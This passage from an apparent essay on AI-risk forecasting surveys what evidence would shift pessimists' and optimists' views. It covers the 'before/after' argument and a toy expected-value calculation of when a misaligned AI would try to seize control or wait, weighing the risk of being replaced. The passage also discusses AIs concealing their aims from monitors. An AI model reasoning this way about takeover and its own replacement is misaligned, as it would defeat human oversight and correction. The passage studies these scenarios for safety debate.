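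A commenter under that post asked what evidence, short of a nearly perfect understanding of a network's internals, would show progress on making AIs care. The commenter thought GPT-4's willingness to carry out tasks was already some evidence, much as people infer that a stranger who helps them cares a little. Another participant, who wasn't Soares, answered that a good theoretical argument would be enough, such as the argument that animals care about their offspring because the genes of those that didn't would have spread less. The first commenter was surprised, since pessimists usually reject such arguments about AI. The second replied that an AI could change the pressures that training puts on it. A third person suggested testing AIs in situations unlike their training, which is close to what the bookshop trial does.

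Yudkowsky's acknowledged updates came after the evidence arrived, which isn't the same as naming a result in advance.

Byrnes has been more specific, though the three results he said might confuse him all concern models very different from any in use now. He also told Liron that language models would gradually become ruthless if they ever learned to invent and build on whole new fields by themselves. A model that did this for a long time and stayed kind would therefore be evidence against his view.

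Hubinger lowered his probability that pretraining alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model after models remained mere predictors through a great deal of scaling. He and his coauthors had argued in 2023 that models were likely to remain so. His remaining worry is heavy training on long tasks, which he thinks researchers can already study using model organisms. Such an experiment could support or weaken his view before any company trains that way at scale.

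Liron, also a pessimist, made a smaller change to his view after using Claude Code. He had expected that even an AI told to make a cup of coffee would want to go on and optimize the universe. He now thinks it is easier than he believed to build agents that work for a while and then stop for the next command. He calls the update slight but significant, and he remains a pessimist. His update is a good example of giving some weight to evidence from a system that only partly qualifies.

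The optimists have been less explicit than Byrnes. Barnett and his co-founders say that suspicion of a friendly coworker needs specific evidence, which implies that an AI caught plotting in ordinary use would count against their view. Garriga-Alonso, as quoted by Transformer, argues that developers can safely fail many times because new models need a lot of capital, they improve rather slowly during training, and progress has been "extremely smooth". His case for learning from mistakes depends on no model suddenly pulling far ahead of the others, so he would have to reconsider if one did.

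### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares have an objection that the bookshop trial would not answer. They argue that any system people can test safely is, by definition, too weak to win if it turns against them. They call the period when AI is this weak "before", and the period when a superintelligence could kill everyone "after". Alignment methods can be tested only before, but they "need to work after the gap, on the first try." Soares's example is Newton's mechanics, which passed centuries of tests and still gave wrong answers at very high energies, though humanity could survive that mistake. He adds that an AI will be able to tell a real chance to seize power from a simulated one, so a simulation can't substitute for the real situation.

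This objection is awkward for the fourth and fifth conditions because a safe trial can include a real chance to overspend a shop's budget but not a real chance to take over the world. Even if all the agents in the trial were honest about small gains, they could still be dishonest about a large one.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and his co-founders answer that there is no sharp line between before and after. They compare AI to a programme that genetically engineers people to be smarter over many generations. The enhanced people would eventually be able to defeat everybody else, but others would have many intermediate generations in which to notice problems and change course. Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated something like this with a story about dragons that will roast the people who enslaved them, whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly. Barnett and his co-founders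 reply that nobody can learn much about growing up from animals that don't exist. In a comment on Soares's response, Pope goes further and argues that human values are easy for a network to learn and use in its decisions, so developers will have an aligned AI before they have one capable of destroying civilization.

Gradual progress helps only if misaligned AIs reveal themselves while they are still weak enough to lose. As a toy example, suppose an AI would gain 9 by taking control and lose 1 if it tried and failed. If its chance of success is p, trying is worth 9p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 10%. Such an AI would be willing to try long before it was likely to win, and people would usually see the attempt fail.

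But the AI might do better to wait. If its chance of success is 15% now and will be 90% in a year, trying now is worth 9 × 0.15 − 0.85 = 0.5, and trying next year is worth 9 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 8. But if it expects with 95% probability that its developers will replace it by then, waiting is worth only 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, so it tries now. Companies do replace their models within months, which counts in favour of the answer by degrees. This no longer applies if the AI expects its successors to share its goals, because then it can leave the attempt to them.

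Some researchers who are fairly relaxed about current models still expect more problems once AI surpasses humans. Transformer reports that Amodei thinks problems are particularly likely when AI systems become more powerful than humans, because the range of things they could do, including hiding what they do, "expands radically". Greenblatt told Transformer that a lot starts breaking down once models are qualitatively very superhuman. Both can be right even if ability rises smoothly, since an AI can still pass the point where people can check its work.

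Hubinger suggests a way to get evidence that doesn't depend on the AI revealing its aims through its behavior. A more capable model can act better in a test, but it isn't clear that it can also avoid thinking about the act. If researchers could read such thoughts reliably, they could examine an AI's reasons for behaving well while it was still weak, and a patient AI would gain less by waiting. The work of Heidari and colleagues is an early version of this, but its score ranks a test and a real conversation correctly only somewhat more than 70% of the time, which is far from reliable enough.
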